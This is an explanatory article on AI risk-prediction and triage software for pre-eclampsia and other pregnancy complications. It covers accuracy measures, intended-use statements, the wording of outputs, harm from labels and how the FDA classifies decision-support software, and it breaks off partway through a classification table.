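# AI risk screening in maternity care as decision support: intended use, risk thresholds, triage and clinician review

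## Screening, triage and diagnosis in maternity care

Maternity risk software estimates which pregnant or recently delivered women are likely to develop a complication, or which a clinician should see first. Its makers usually call it decision support, meaning that it supplies information or a recommendation and a clinician makes the decision. How the clinician can reasonably use the output depends on whether the software is screening, triaging or diagnosing. These tasks are easy to confuse because a single condition can require all three within one pregnancy.

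Most of this software targets pre-eclampsia, the example used here. *Artificial intelligence for early prediction of gestational diabetes mellitus and preeclampsia* (Barada and Selvanambi, 2026) defines it as new high blood pressure with dysfunction in several organs after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and reports that it affects 2–8% of pregnancies worldwide. It is a major cause of death among mothers and babies and can progress before a woman notices anything wrong.

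### One condition, three questions

Screening sorts people without a diagnosis by their chance of having or developing a condition, so that some get a further test, closer monitoring or prevention. For example, at a routine appointment at about 12 weeks, a midwife enters a woman's history and blood pressure into a model, perhaps with a blood test and an ultrasound measurement. The woman feels well and by definition cannot yet have pre-eclampsia, but the model estimates the probability that she will develop it later. The preventive treatment for pre-eclampsia is low-dose aspirin. *The inverted pyramid of care in modern-day obstetrics* (Magee, von Dadelszen and Nicolaides, 2026) proposes building antenatal care around this early assessment and screening a subgroup of women again in mid or late pregnancy. In the traditional schedule, visits instead become more frequent towards term because most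 complications arise late.

At 33 weeks the same woman sends a message about a headache. Most headaches in pregnancy are harmless, but a few are a symptom of severe pre-eclampsia. Triage is deciding whether she comes in now, tomorrow or at her next appointment, and whom she sees when she arrives. The decision comes before anyone knows the cause, and it can be right even if she turns out to be well. Her 12-week risk estimate is not enough to make this decision, since women with low estimates also develop pre-eclampsia.

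When the woman comes in, a clinician measures her blood pressure, repeats the reading, tests her urine and blood for signs of organ problems, and compares the findings with accepted criteria. Diagnosis, the judgement that this particular woman has the condition now, happens only after these steps.

Some triage tools are used after diagnosis. The PIERS models, for instance, estimate the risk of serious harm to women who already have high blood pressure in pregnancy. *Digital and AI-assisted approaches across the preeclampsia care pathway* (Emilia, Susaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study of a mobile version in which 37 nurses and midwives completed more than 500 assessments at a median of about five minutes each. The study shows that staff can use such a tool, but it did not establish whether women then reached care sooner.

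### Four kinds of tool

**Early-pregnancy risk models** usually run once, in the first trimester. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of such models, including a neural network developed on 30,437 pregnancies. The network estimates a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia from ten inputs: her age, weight, height, ethnicity and medical history, the interval since her last pregnancy, her mean arterial pressure, the resistance to blood flow in the arteries of the womb, and two placental proteins measured in her blood. The result goes to whoever runs the early appointment and can offer aspirin or extra visits. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of unaffected women, the network identified 53% of those who later developed the condition.

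A single risk estimate made early in pregnancy becomes outdated, which **models that update from the health record** are meant to address. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Dynamic and Short-Term Prediction of Preeclampsia*, built one from 58,839 pregnancies at three New York hospitals. It uses data already in the record, including demographic details, obstetric history, the median and spread of recent blood pressures, and the latest laboratory values. From these it estimates the chance that pre-eclampsia will begin within the next one, two or four weeks, rather than at any point in the pregnancy. Blood pressure contributed most to the predictions, but at 32 weeks the full model still did better than blood pressure alone. Li and colleagues tested it only on past records, so no clinician has acted on its estimates. In practice, a midwife or obstetrician would most likely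 use it to decide how soon the next check should be.

**Alarms from vital signs or fetal heart traces** work over minutes or days. They use measurements such as pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation, taken by a bedside monitor or wearable device, or a cardiotocograph trace, which records the baby's heart rate alongside the mother's contractions. The output is an alert or a category, usually read by hospital staff at the bedside, though some designs also alert the woman. *Transforming perinatal health with AI-predictive models in precision and digital innovations* (Kaveh, Khedri and Sohrabei, 2026) reviews 16 studies in this area, including studies of a prototype wristwatch in Kenya that alerts both the woman and her carers, and a chest patch tried on 20 women in their first month after birth. Buyers of fetal-trace alarms need to ask exactly what the alarm predicts, because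 scores for different targets are not comparable. Some models reproduce the category an expert would assign to the trace, others detect oxygen shortage or acid in the baby's blood, and others predict the newborn's condition (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Research progress of artificial intelligence applications in obstetrics*). Experts also disagree considerably when they read the same trace, which limits what a model trained on their labels can learn.

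Systems that sort patients' messages only do triage. Noora Health, a non-profit organisation that supports families after hospital care in India, receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, TRACE. The system takes the message, the programme in which the patient is enrolled (antenatal or postnatal care, for example) and her profile, including the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. A language model translates the message and extracts the symptoms. Fixed rules written by clinicians then label the message as an emergency or not, and nurses read the label and can override it. The profile matters because reduced fetal movement, for example, counts as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. Other designs allow a third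 label. In *Script Gap* (2025), a study of Indian-language messages, the model's instructions include a label for insufficient information and tell it to choose "emergency" when the choice between the two is unclear.

### Accuracy, worked through on 10,000 women

Every one of these tools misses some women who will develop the condition and flags some who will not, and the usual measures of accuracy count these mistakes in different ways. For example, in an invented population of 10,000 women in early pregnancy, 300 will develop pre-eclampsia. A model assigns each woman a risk, and the clinic flags everyone at or above a chosen value, the risk threshold. Choosing that value is a judgement about harms and staffing as much as about statistics. Suppose the tool flags 75% of the future cases and leaves 90% of the other women unflagged.

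| | Will develop pre-eclampsia | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 970 | 1,195 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 8,730 | 8,805 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, 225 of 300, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 8,730 of 9,700, or 90%. Both use the table's columns, which group pregnancies by outcome. A midwife knows whether the tool flagged a woman but not how the pregnancy will turn out, so she needs the predictive values, which use the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who are cases, 225 of 1,195, or 18.8%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged women who are not cases, 8,730 of 8,805, or 99.1%.

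The tool finds 225 cases, misses 75 and raises 970 false alarms, more than four for every case found. That may be acceptable if a positive result leads to an offer of aspirin, but it would be far too many false alarms if it led to early delivery.

The negative predictive value of 99.1% makes the tool look somewhat better than it is. Because 97% of women in this population do not develop pre-eclampsia, a tool that flagged nobody would have a negative predictive value of 97%. Not being flagged lowers a woman's estimated risk from 3% to 0.9%.

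Calibration, which is separate from ranking, is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 5% of the women it assigns a 5% risk develop the condition. If a fault then doubled every risk this model predicted, the women would stay in the same order, so any measure of ranking would be unchanged. But a clinic with a 5% threshold would flag every woman whose real risk is 2.5% or more, and would tell each of them a risk double her real one.

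The measure papers report most often is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which measures how well a model ranks cases above non-cases. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-cases flagged as the threshold falls from the highest risk to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-case. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

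The invented tool would have an AUROC of about 0.92 if the scores of cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Liu and colleagues class anything above 0.9 as excellent, yet 81% of the tool's flags are false alarms. AUROC compares one case with one non-case, as if the two were equally common, but the clinic has 32 non-cases for every case. The 10% of non-cases that the tool flags therefore outnumber the 75% of cases that it flags.

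At the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool's positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. With 40 future cases among the 10,000 women, the tool correctly flags 30 women and wrongly flags 996, so its positive predictive value drops to 2.9%. With 5,000 cases, it rises to 88%.

At 34 weeks' gestation, the model from Li and colleagues predicted pre-eclampsia over the next two weeks with an AUROC of 0.866. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, it also flagged 43% of the women who did not develop pre-eclampsia in that time. Its positive predictive value was 1.8%, or about one correct flag in 56, largely because very few women develop the condition in any given fortnight. That was still roughly twice the predictive value of a conventional risk score.

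TRACE, by contrast, was tested on 427 messages, a third of which were emergencies. It caught 81% of the emergencies. Its published scores imply a specificity of only about 74%, well below the invented tool's 90%, but about 62% of its flags were correct because emergencies were so common in the test.

In real screening, the disease is rarer and the women are more varied than in a selective study sample, so a model can look far better in the study than it would in a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence for Early Detection of Preeclampsia and Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* gives this as a reason to distrust results from selectively sampled records.

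### How much of this has reached care

Most published work stops at building a model. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count, found 90 studies, containing 1,439 models, that predicted preterm birth, stillbirth or babies small for their gestational age from routine clinical data. Only 11 studies reported external validation, meaning a test on data from outside the development set, and seven of those used data from a different time period. In at least five of the preterm-birth studies, half of the women in the data had delivered early, compared with 6–11% in most of the large cohorts.

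The reviewers judged every model evaluation to be at high risk of bias. Some models used inputs that are unavailable at the time of prediction, such as birth weight or the method of delivery. Quality had not improved in studies published since 2022. Machine learning did not clearly outperform logistic regression, the standard older method. For preterm birth and small babies, the best models of each type showed no significant difference in AUROC. Only six of the 90 studies included an analysis of whether acting on the model would do more good than harm at different thresholds.

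The headline figures for pre-eclampsia look stronger, but they weaken outside the place where the model was built. Liu and colleagues pooled 26 studies and found an AUROC of 0.91. In the six studies that tested a model on outside data, the pooled sensitivity was 68%, and the plausible range for a new setting was 25% to 94%. A hospital buying such a model on its published record would have little idea whether it would catch most cases or miss most of them. *Preeclampsia Screening* suggests this is likely because populations differ in ethnic origin, height, weight and frequency of the disease, and a model fitted to one population still relies on assumptions drawn from that population when it is used in another.

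Even fewer tools have reached clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Clinical Decision Support Systems for Pregnancy Care* (2024) covers 30 studies published up to 2022, of which three discussed implementation, and only as a concept or a pilot. The pattern is similar in more recent work. *Artificial intelligence technologies in pregnancy and childbirth care* (Cho and Ahn, 2026), a review written for nurses, covers 20 studies from 2015 to 2025. Fourteen concerned risk prediction models and one concerned clinical decision support. One of the 20 was a randomised trial.

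These reviews count publications, though, so they can miss software that hospitals use but nobody has written up. Emilia and colleagues cite a survey in which 68% of 425 American obstetric hospitals said they had adopted electronic decision-support tools for pre-eclampsia. The survey did not record whether staff followed the tools or whether women's outcomes improved, and such tools need not contain a prediction model. TRACE is the clearest case of a system in daily use. It has sorted 152,421 messages since its launch and flagged 18.7% of them as emergencies, but the evidence on how well it works comes from the organisations that built it.

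## Stating what the output means and what it is for

A hospital can apply a published accuracy figure to its own patients only if it knows what the tool is for. The maker explains this in the intended use statement. Regulators use that statement to decide the software's legal class, and the hospital's risk threshold, staffing and test plan all depend on it.

### An intended use statement in eight parts

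A usable statement covers the population, the user, the moment in care, the inputs, the outcome, the time horizon, the form of the output and the action that follows. Outcome and time horizon need separate entries because different tools predict the same condition over very different periods. A 2% chance of pre-eclampsia in the next fortnight calls for a much faster response than a 2% chance over the whole pregnancy.

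Here is a full statement for an invented tool that a clinic runs at about 12 weeks:

The software estimates the chance that a woman will develop pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks of pregnancy. It is for women aged 18 or over who are carrying one baby, are between 11 weeks and 13 weeks 6 days pregnant by ultrasound, and are not already taking aspirin. A midwife or doctor trained to use the software runs it once, at the first-trimester appointment. The user enters the woman's age, height, weight, medical and obstetric history, and that day's mean arterial pressure. If any of these is missing, the software gives no result. Otherwise, it shows the chance in the form "about 1 in 20" and flags it if it is at or above the clinic's approved risk threshold. If the result is flagged, the user checks the inputs and whether the woman can safely take aspirin, discusses low-dose aspirin with her, and records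 the decision. If it is not flagged, she continues routine antenatal care and can still have aspirin if her history alone qualifies her. The result is not intended for assessing symptoms or diagnosing pre-eclampsia.

And here is a bad one:

> Our AI tool analyses patient data to identify pregnancies at high risk of pre-eclampsia, to help care teams detect the condition early and act in time. It does not diagnose pre-eclampsia.

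Each gap in this wording allows a use that perhaps nobody has tested. A buyer could easily overlook it because it reads like ordinary product copy.

| Part | Bad version | What the wording permits |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "pregnancies" | A clinic runs it on twin pregnancies, which the maker may never have tested |
| User | "care teams" | A call handler with no clinical training reads the result and acts on it |
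| Moment in care | "early" | A midwife runs it at 30 weeks because a woman has a headache |
| Inputs | "patient data" | The software fills in a missing blood pressure, or takes one from a previous pregnancy |
| Outcome | "pre-eclampsia" and "high-risk pregnancies" | The maker quotes accuracy for whichever of the two is easier to predict |
| Time horizon | none | Staff treat a 12-week result as current at 36 weeks |
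| Form of output | "identify" | An update lowers the threshold and doubles the flags, and the statement still fits |
| Action | "act in time" | Staff respond with anything from a leaflet to early delivery |

### Three wordings of one result

Suppose the software estimates that a woman at 12 weeks has a 5% chance of developing pre-eclampsia. Reporting this as "Pre-eclampsia detected" would be false so early in pregnancy. A doctor who reads this in her record at a later visit may take it for an established diagnosis, and the woman would reasonably believe she is ill.

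"High risk" is easier to defend, because 5% may well be high compared with other women at the clinic. But 19 of every 20 women with this result will not develop pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks, and many people who hear "high risk" will imagine much worse odds. The clinician also can't tell from the label which condition the woman is at risk of or over what period, so one clinician may respond with aspirin and another with weekly scans.

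A pre-eclampsia screening output such as "About 1 in 20 before 37 weeks; consider aspirin" gives the probability, the time horizon and the action. The probability is accurate only if the tool is well calibrated. The woman needs a fuller explanation than the clinician does, for example: "You do not have pre-eclampsia now. Of 20 women with a result like yours, about one develops it before 37 weeks and 19 do not. Aspirin can lower that chance."

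People who did not produce a result can easily misdescribe it. *Study: Machine learning tool predicts preeclampsia risk*, a news item from the American nurse leaders' association (AONL) about the short-term model from Li and colleagues, refers to "tools for diagnosing preeclampsia" instead of tools for predicting it. HealthDay's headline, *Machine learning model accurately predicts pregnant women at risk for preeclampsia* (2026), gives no time horizon and uses "accurately" even though few of the model's flags were correct. If professional readers are this imprecise in print, staff in a busy clinic will be too, so it is safest to state the time horizon in the output itself rather than in a manual.

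### When there is no flag

In the worked example of 10,000 women, about 1 in 117 of the unflagged group still developed pre-eclampsia. Although that chance is small, labelling an unflagged woman "low risk" or showing a green tick is dangerous if it leads her, or the person who answers her call, to ignore a headache at 33 weeks.

A better wording for the clinician is: "This estimate is below the threshold for offering aspirin. Pre-eclampsia is still possible, including after 37 weeks, a period this estimate does not cover. Continue routine blood pressure checks. Assess new symptoms without reference to this result." The message for the woman should list the symptoms to report, such as a severe headache, disturbed vision or pain below the ribs, and give a number she can call at any hour.

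The software also has to distinguish "no flag" from "no result" by explicitly labelling missing data, as some message-sorting designs do. If it shows nothing in either case, a woman whose blood pressure nobody entered looks the same as a woman with a low estimated risk.

False reassurance affects some groups of women more than others. Bashir, Salad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes*, trace this partly to training data with too few women from ethnic minorities, poor households and rural areas. A model that is less sensitive for these women fails to flag more of their true cases, and they then go without aspirin or closer monitoring. A single figure for how often unflagged women develop the condition can therefore be correct on average but understate the risk for some women. The clinician should have to hand any figures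 the maker has for separate groups, and the statement should make clear if there are none.

### Why a disclaimer does not settle the matter

Makers often add "not a diagnosis" to the output and assume this settles what it means, but the disclaimer only states how they intend the result to be understood. It doesn't control how staff use it. If a clinic starts a woman on blood pressure drugs because the screen shows "pre-eclampsia: high risk", and nobody takes her blood pressure, the clinic has used the output as a diagnosis, whether or not it carries the disclaimer.

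One proposed test is whether a clinician examines the woman to check the flag before treating her. Without that examination, the flag serves as the diagnosis. The test works well for triage, where a flagged message about a headache brings the woman in, a clinician examines her, and treatment depends on the findings.

This test gives the wrong answer for aspirin. At 12 weeks the clinician offers aspirin on the risk estimate alone, after checking that the woman can take it safely. No examination could confirm the flag, because there is no disease yet to find. The test would therefore count the 12-week tool as diagnostic, even though nobody has judged that the woman has pre-eclampsia and the aspirin is meant to prevent it.

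A better test of whether an output is a risk estimate or a diagnosis is whether the action it supports would still be right if the woman does not have the condition now. Offering aspirin would still be right, because the offer rests on a 1 in 20 chance and was reasonable for all 20 women, including the 19 who would have stayed well. Here the output is a risk estimate and the action is prevention. Blood pressure drugs, however, are right only if her pressure is actually high, which someone has to establish by measuring it. If clinicians rely on the software's output alone instead of a measurement, the output is functioning as a diagnosis.

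The test also works for urgent triage, since a clinic can ask a woman to come in tonight without first making a diagnosis. But an action can pass the test and still be a bad idea. Delivering a baby early to prevent pre-eclampsia that might develop later is preventive, as aspirin is, but it can do far more harm to a woman and baby who would have been fine. Passing the test shows only that the action does not presuppose a diagnosis. The clinic still has to show that the estimated risk is high enough to justify the action, which is a question of where to set the threshold.

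### Harm from the label, and harm from silence

A high-risk label can do harm even when the estimate behind it is correct. Ji and Wang (2026), in *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, describe two ways it might cause anxiety. First, a woman may mistake a probability for a certainty, particularly if the counselling is short and the software seems objective. Second, she may take extra monitoring as confirmation that something is wrong, even though her clinicians mean it to reassure her. In Ji and Wang's example, a woman's pre-eclampsia risk moves from "moderate" to "high" at 22 weeks, and she suddenly has weekly visits, home blood pressure readings and another scan.

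Most of the evidence comes from related fields. Ji and Wang cite a systematic review in which false-positive prenatal screening results raised women's anxiety in the short term, even when later tests ruled the problem out. They also cite studies in which women labelled as high risk for preterm birth were more anxious. This second finding is weaker support, because those women may also have been anxious for other reasons, such as a frightening earlier pregnancy. Software that predicts obstetric risk could plausibly have a similar effect, but nobody has measured its size, and Ji and Wang concede that there is almost no direct research into how such software affects mental health.

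Still, a clinic can work out who would bear the burden. In the worked example, about four-fifths of the flagged women would have stayed well anyway.

Withholding the estimate also does harm. A woman who does not know her risk cannot decide whether to take aspirin, and she has less reason to report a symptom quickly. Ji and Wang acknowledge that prediction could allow earlier counselling, preventive treatment and transfer to a better-equipped hospital. The risk is also hard to conceal, because a woman will notice that she has more appointments than her friends and may draw her own conclusions.

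The reply is convincing where an effective action follows the flag, as with aspirin. It is much weaker where the only follow-up is extra monitoring of uncertain value, because the flag then worries the woman without protecting her. The argument from anxiety is therefore mainly a reason to drop flags that lead to no effective action, and to discuss the risk estimate, its uncertainty and the care on offer in the same conversation. A midwife can also ask the woman beforehand whether she wants the number or only the recommendation. Ji and Wang suggest adding standard anxiety questionnaires to staged roll-outs, which would cost little and begin to fill the gap in the evidence.

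That conversation is also the natural place to tell her that software produced the estimate. *Where is this coming from?* (Balloli, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It reports on four focus groups with 24 people in and around Michigan: women who were pregnant or had recently given birth, clinicians, and health workers such as doulas. They discussed a tool that answers pregnancy questions, not one that predicts risk, and the sample is too small to show how common any view is. The three kinds of participant disagreed about what makes information credible, but all three wanted transparency and some recourse when the tool gets things wrong. The paper concludes that trustworthiness has to be "inspectable and not asserted". A line at the bottom of a letter that mentions "advanced AI" would not meet that standard. A midwife could instead say, "A computer program worked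 this out from your history and today's blood pressure. I have checked what went into it. If any of it looks wrong to you, tell me and we will run it again."

### A model whose first action is outreach

American health insurers use risk models to choose which members to contact, so their flags lead to outreach rather than directly to a drug or an examination. *Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care Using Machine Learning* (2023) describes a system that helps an insurer's care managers find women at risk of complications. Because insurers may not know which members are pregnant, the system includes a separate model to predict pregnancy.

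Waymark, which provides community-based care to people on Medicaid (public health insurance for Americans with low incomes), has a more recent model. Its researchers developed the model using data from 190,698 women in 26 states and Washington, DC, according to the abstract of the preprint *Early Detection of High Risk Pregnancies Using Clinical and Social Data*. The model combines insurance claims with social data, such as household income and distance to a hospital with a maternity unit. In its press release, Waymark (2026) says the next step after a prediction is to connect women with care coordinators, pharmacists, therapists and community health workers.

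A vague output is easier to tolerate when it prompts a phone call, because a wrong flag mostly means an unnecessary call, and the worker who makes the call can find out what the woman needs. The same flag would be a poor basis for prescribing aspirin. The model predicts a composite of severe maternal complications, admission of the baby to intensive care, and a list of "adverse pregnancy outcomes". Patel, Akileswaran and Basu break that list down in the supplementary tables to their preprint, *Early Detection of High-Risk Pregnancies with Integrated Clinical and Social Data*. Among women with an adverse pregnancy outcome, the most common was waters breaking before labour (28%), while 21% had gestational diabetes, 20% had pre-eclampsia and 3% had a stillbirth. A flag does not show which of these outcomes is predicted.

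The "89% accuracy" in the press release's subheading matches the 89.4% in the supplementary tables. Accuracy is the share of all women whom the model classified correctly. But about 38% of the women had an adverse outcome, so a model that flagged nobody would have been 62% accurate. Sensitivity was 81.3% and specificity 94.3%. At these rates, the model would correctly flag about 307 of every 1,000 women, miss 71 and wrongly flag 35. About one in nine unflagged women still had an adverse outcome, which is a good reason never to tell an unflagged woman that she is at low risk.

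A model can also have high accuracy and still be useless. Patel and colleagues report that a simple logistic regression for severe maternal complications, which were rare, was 97.8% accurate but found only 1.7% of the cases.

*Timely preterm birth prediction among pregnant women in Medicaid* reports its result more plainly. About 1 in 7 women in the highest risk group gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with about 1 in 30 overall. A care manager could use these figures to plan a week's calls, even though they sound far less impressive than 89%.

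There are also reasons to doubt that Waymark's figures would hold elsewhere. Patel and colleagues tested the model on 100 random splits of the same data, from pregnancies first recorded in 2017 and 2018, and not on data from a later period or another source. Using clinical and demographic data alone, their machine learning model had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.579 for logistic regression. The gap is surprisingly large, because the two approaches usually differ little in this field. The pre-eclampsia models in *Development and validation of an interpretable longitudinal preeclampsia risk prediction* reached 0.76 to 0.80, though they predicted a single condition. Complex interactions between risk factors might explain the gap, or the inputs might contain information from after the moment of prediction. The supplement describes the inputs in one place as coming from the nine months before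 the first pregnancy visit, but in another it defines many of them by calendar year 2017. For a woman first seen in October 2017, the second definition would include data from the weeks after that visit. A buyer should ask the developers which definition they used.

According to the abstract, the model also identified risk a median of 55 days before traditional clinical indicators appeared. This lead time was measured in the data and doesn't yet show whether a call made in those 55 days prevents an adverse outcome. Some women also enter the data too late for much prevention. Among those with an adverse outcome, about a third had their first recorded pregnancy visit at 20 weeks or later, and nearly 9% at 37 weeks or later.

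Waymark also claims to have eliminated racial bias, based on the model's sensitivity in Black and White women. This was almost equal once the model included social data (81.1% and 81.6%). For Hispanic women it was 76.5%, and their gap with White women had widened slightly, from 4.2 to 5.1 percentage points. Contrary to the claim, adding the social data also made false alarms more common among Black women than White women. Among women who had no adverse outcome, the model wrongly flagged 3.9% of Black women and 5.8% of White women without the social data, and 7.3% and 4.7% with it. This may be acceptable as a way to find more cases if the flag leads to an offer of help, but it would be much harder to defend if the flag led to something a woman might want to avoid.

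### Using a score for another purpose

People tend to find new uses for a stored score. An insurer might want to forecast costs from it, or a hospital to plan beds. Ji and Wang warn about reproductive data reaching employers and insurers, who may use it against the woman. Each new use changes at least one of the eight parts, usually the user and the action, and evidence for the original use does not support the new one. Bed planning can work with poor predictions for individuals if the estimated total number of cases is good, but a decision about one woman's care needs a good prediction for her.

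In a subtler example, the Waymark study changed the county data fed to its trained model to represent more nurse practitioners, shorter distances to care and less poverty, and reported that adverse outcomes would fall by 31.8%. This uses a model that predicts who will have complications to estimate what would prevent them. Counties with more nurse practitioners differ from other counties in many ways, and the model cannot separate the effect of the staff from the effects of those other differences. By contrast, *Time-series prediction of adverse birth outcomes in the U.S*, which forecasts national trends, states that its subgroup results are only population-level signals and should not be read as causes or as an individual woman's risk.

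For the invented 12-week tool, the hospital can store each estimate with its purpose and an expiry date of 37 weeks. It can also keep the estimate off the screen that staff use to triage symptoms, because an old estimate of "1 in 300" could only make a new headache look less urgent than it is.

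## Whether United States law treats the tool as a medical device

An American maker of the 12-week pre-eclampsia tool needs to know whether it can sell the software without going through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. US law exempts only some decision-support software from the definition of a device, so calling the product "decision support" is not enough to exempt it. Whether the tool is exempt depends on its intended use, particularly what goes into the software, who reads the result and how quickly that person has to act.

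Congress created the exemption in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paragraph (1)(E) of that section sets four criteria, all of which decision support software must meet to be exempt. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

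The criteria apply to each software function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. A decision-support function that meets all four criteria is not a device. A function that fails any of them is legally a device, but it may fall under enforcement discretion, which means the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce the device rules for it. Otherwise, the FDA actively oversees the function, and its maker may need clearance or approval before selling it.

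### The four criteria

Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body. The FDA uses "pattern" to mean repeated measurements, such as a heart tracing or the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A blood pressure reading from a routine appointment generally does not count as a pattern. The software may also use a finished laboratory result, but it fails the criterion if it turns the instrument's raw response into that result.

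Cases between a single reading and a continuous stream are unclear. In its examples, the FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings from a patient's record as a pattern, but not daily readings from a wearable device. The short-term model from Li and colleagues, which uses the median and spread of recent blood pressures, would therefore probably pass if the readings came from antenatal appointments, but probably not if staff or a monitor recorded them every hour on a ward.

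To meet criterion 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information. This includes a patient's history, symptoms, demographic details and test results, as well as general sources such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. In 2022 the FDA limited patient information to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. It now also accepts less familiar information if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. A gene variant with no established relevance to the prediction still does not qualify. A pregnancy model that uses whatever data improve its predictions could fail for the same reason. The maker of a model that includes county poverty rates, as Waymark's does, would need published evidence that those rates are relevant to a woman's care.

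Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. The FDA defines this professional as someone with a licence, registration or certification to administer health care. That includes a licensed midwife or nurse, but not the pregnant woman, her partner or a call handler without a clinical qualification. A list of options meets the criterion, whether ranked or not, but a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output does not, because the FDA regards it as directing the professional's judgement instead of supporting it.

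Under criterion 4, the professional must be able to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. She needs enough information and time to do this. The FDA said in an October 2022 webinar that even deep neural networks could meet the criteria, and in March 2026 it said the same of software that uses a large language model, if a professional can review the basis of its recommendations.

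### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Under the 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, software failed criterion 3 if it gave "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition". Almost every pre-eclampsia model does this, so almost every one was a device, however well its maker documented it. The FDA had a separate enforcement discretion policy for simple calculations in routine clinical use, such as a score from a clinical guideline. That policy could cover a checklist that added up a woman's risk factors, but not a new machine learning model.

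The 2022 guidance also gave makers a reason to withhold the patient's estimated risk. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the FDA's examples of exempt software included one that used family history, earlier mammogram results and a gene test to recommend more frequent mammograms. Software could apparently base a recommendation on a high risk as long as it did not state the risk. In maternity care, "consider aspirin or extra blood pressure checks" might have been exempt while "about a 1 in 20 chance of birth before 37 weeks" was not, although the second output gives the clinician much more information.

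The FDA deleted the sentence about risk scores in January 2026, but it did not say that a score now meets criterion 3. It introduced enforcement discretion for software that gives a single output, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. At an online meeting on 11 March 2026, an FDA official confirmed that the discretion can cover software whose only output is a risk score, "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate" (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The FDA illustrates that condition with examples but gives no general test for it.

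Enforcement discretion protects the maker less than exemption does. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the two have the same practical result for developers for now, but the FDA can still withdraw its discretion. They find it unclear why the agency did not widen its reading of criterion 3 instead. A hospital signing a five-year contract should ask whether the maker is relying on exemption or enforcement discretion, and who would pay for an FDA submission if the policy changed.

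### Time pressure still counts

Urgency and automation bias still affect a tool's legal status after the 2026 changes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, or to miss what it did not flag. In 2022 the FDA considered both factors under criteria 3 and 4. In 2026 it removed them from its interpretation of criterion 3 but kept them under criterion 4, as FDA officials explained at the March meeting. They reasoned that a clinician who has to act urgently does not have time to weigh other information, and so is more likely to rely on the software.

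The new policy of enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of criterion 3. A tool that gives one output for an urgent decision also fails criterion 4, so the policy does not cover it. The guidance makes this harder to follow because many of its examples still link time-critical decisions to both criteria.

The 2026 text drops one of the FDA's arguments about automation bias. In 2022 the agency warned that a clinician is more likely to accept a single answer as correct than to consider other information, and that a list of options carries less of this risk. That warning would have been hard to reconcile with a policy that favours some single outputs.

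The cardiovascular example above partly shows how urgent a prediction must be for the software to count as a device. If the same software uses the same inputs to predict the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under active oversight. The FDA explained that the clinician would not have enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation, but added that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail criterion 4.

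The time the clinician has to decide is what counts, and the time horizon of the prediction is only a clue to it. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke University suggested that developers could lengthen the prediction window until it exceeded the time a clinician needs to read the relevant literature. He asked whether the FDA had a number of hours or days in mind. The FDA declined to give one, because it depends on the condition and on where in the health system the decision is made. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that the 2026 guidance still leaves the acceptable time frame unclear.

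This uncertainty is a problem for the short-term model from Li and colleagues, which predicts pre-eclampsia over one, two or four weeks. If a midwife uses a two-week estimate at a routine appointment to bring the next check forward, she has time to look at the blood pressures and laboratory values behind it. This resembles software that the FDA leaves alone, such as a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help with planning. But the FDA also describes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings, and it calls that decision time-critical without mentioning a 24-hour limit. A service that collected daily blood pressures from women at home after birth and flagged those likely to need readmission would look very similar.

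### Five maternity tools classified

The table applies the guidance, as it stood in March 2026, to five kinds of maternity tool. The message flag has two rows because its status depends on who reads it. The caesarean tool and the sepsis alarm are the FDA's examples. The author made the other classifications, including that of the haemorrhage alarm, by applying the guidance. They are not FDA rulings, and the agency could classify a real product differently.

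| Tool | Criteria it fails | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Months-ahead risk score from history, one blood pressure and laboratory results | 3, because it gives a single output | Device under enforcement discretion, if the clinician can review its basis |
| The same score, with software reading the ultrasound image | 1, 2 and 3 | Device under active oversight |
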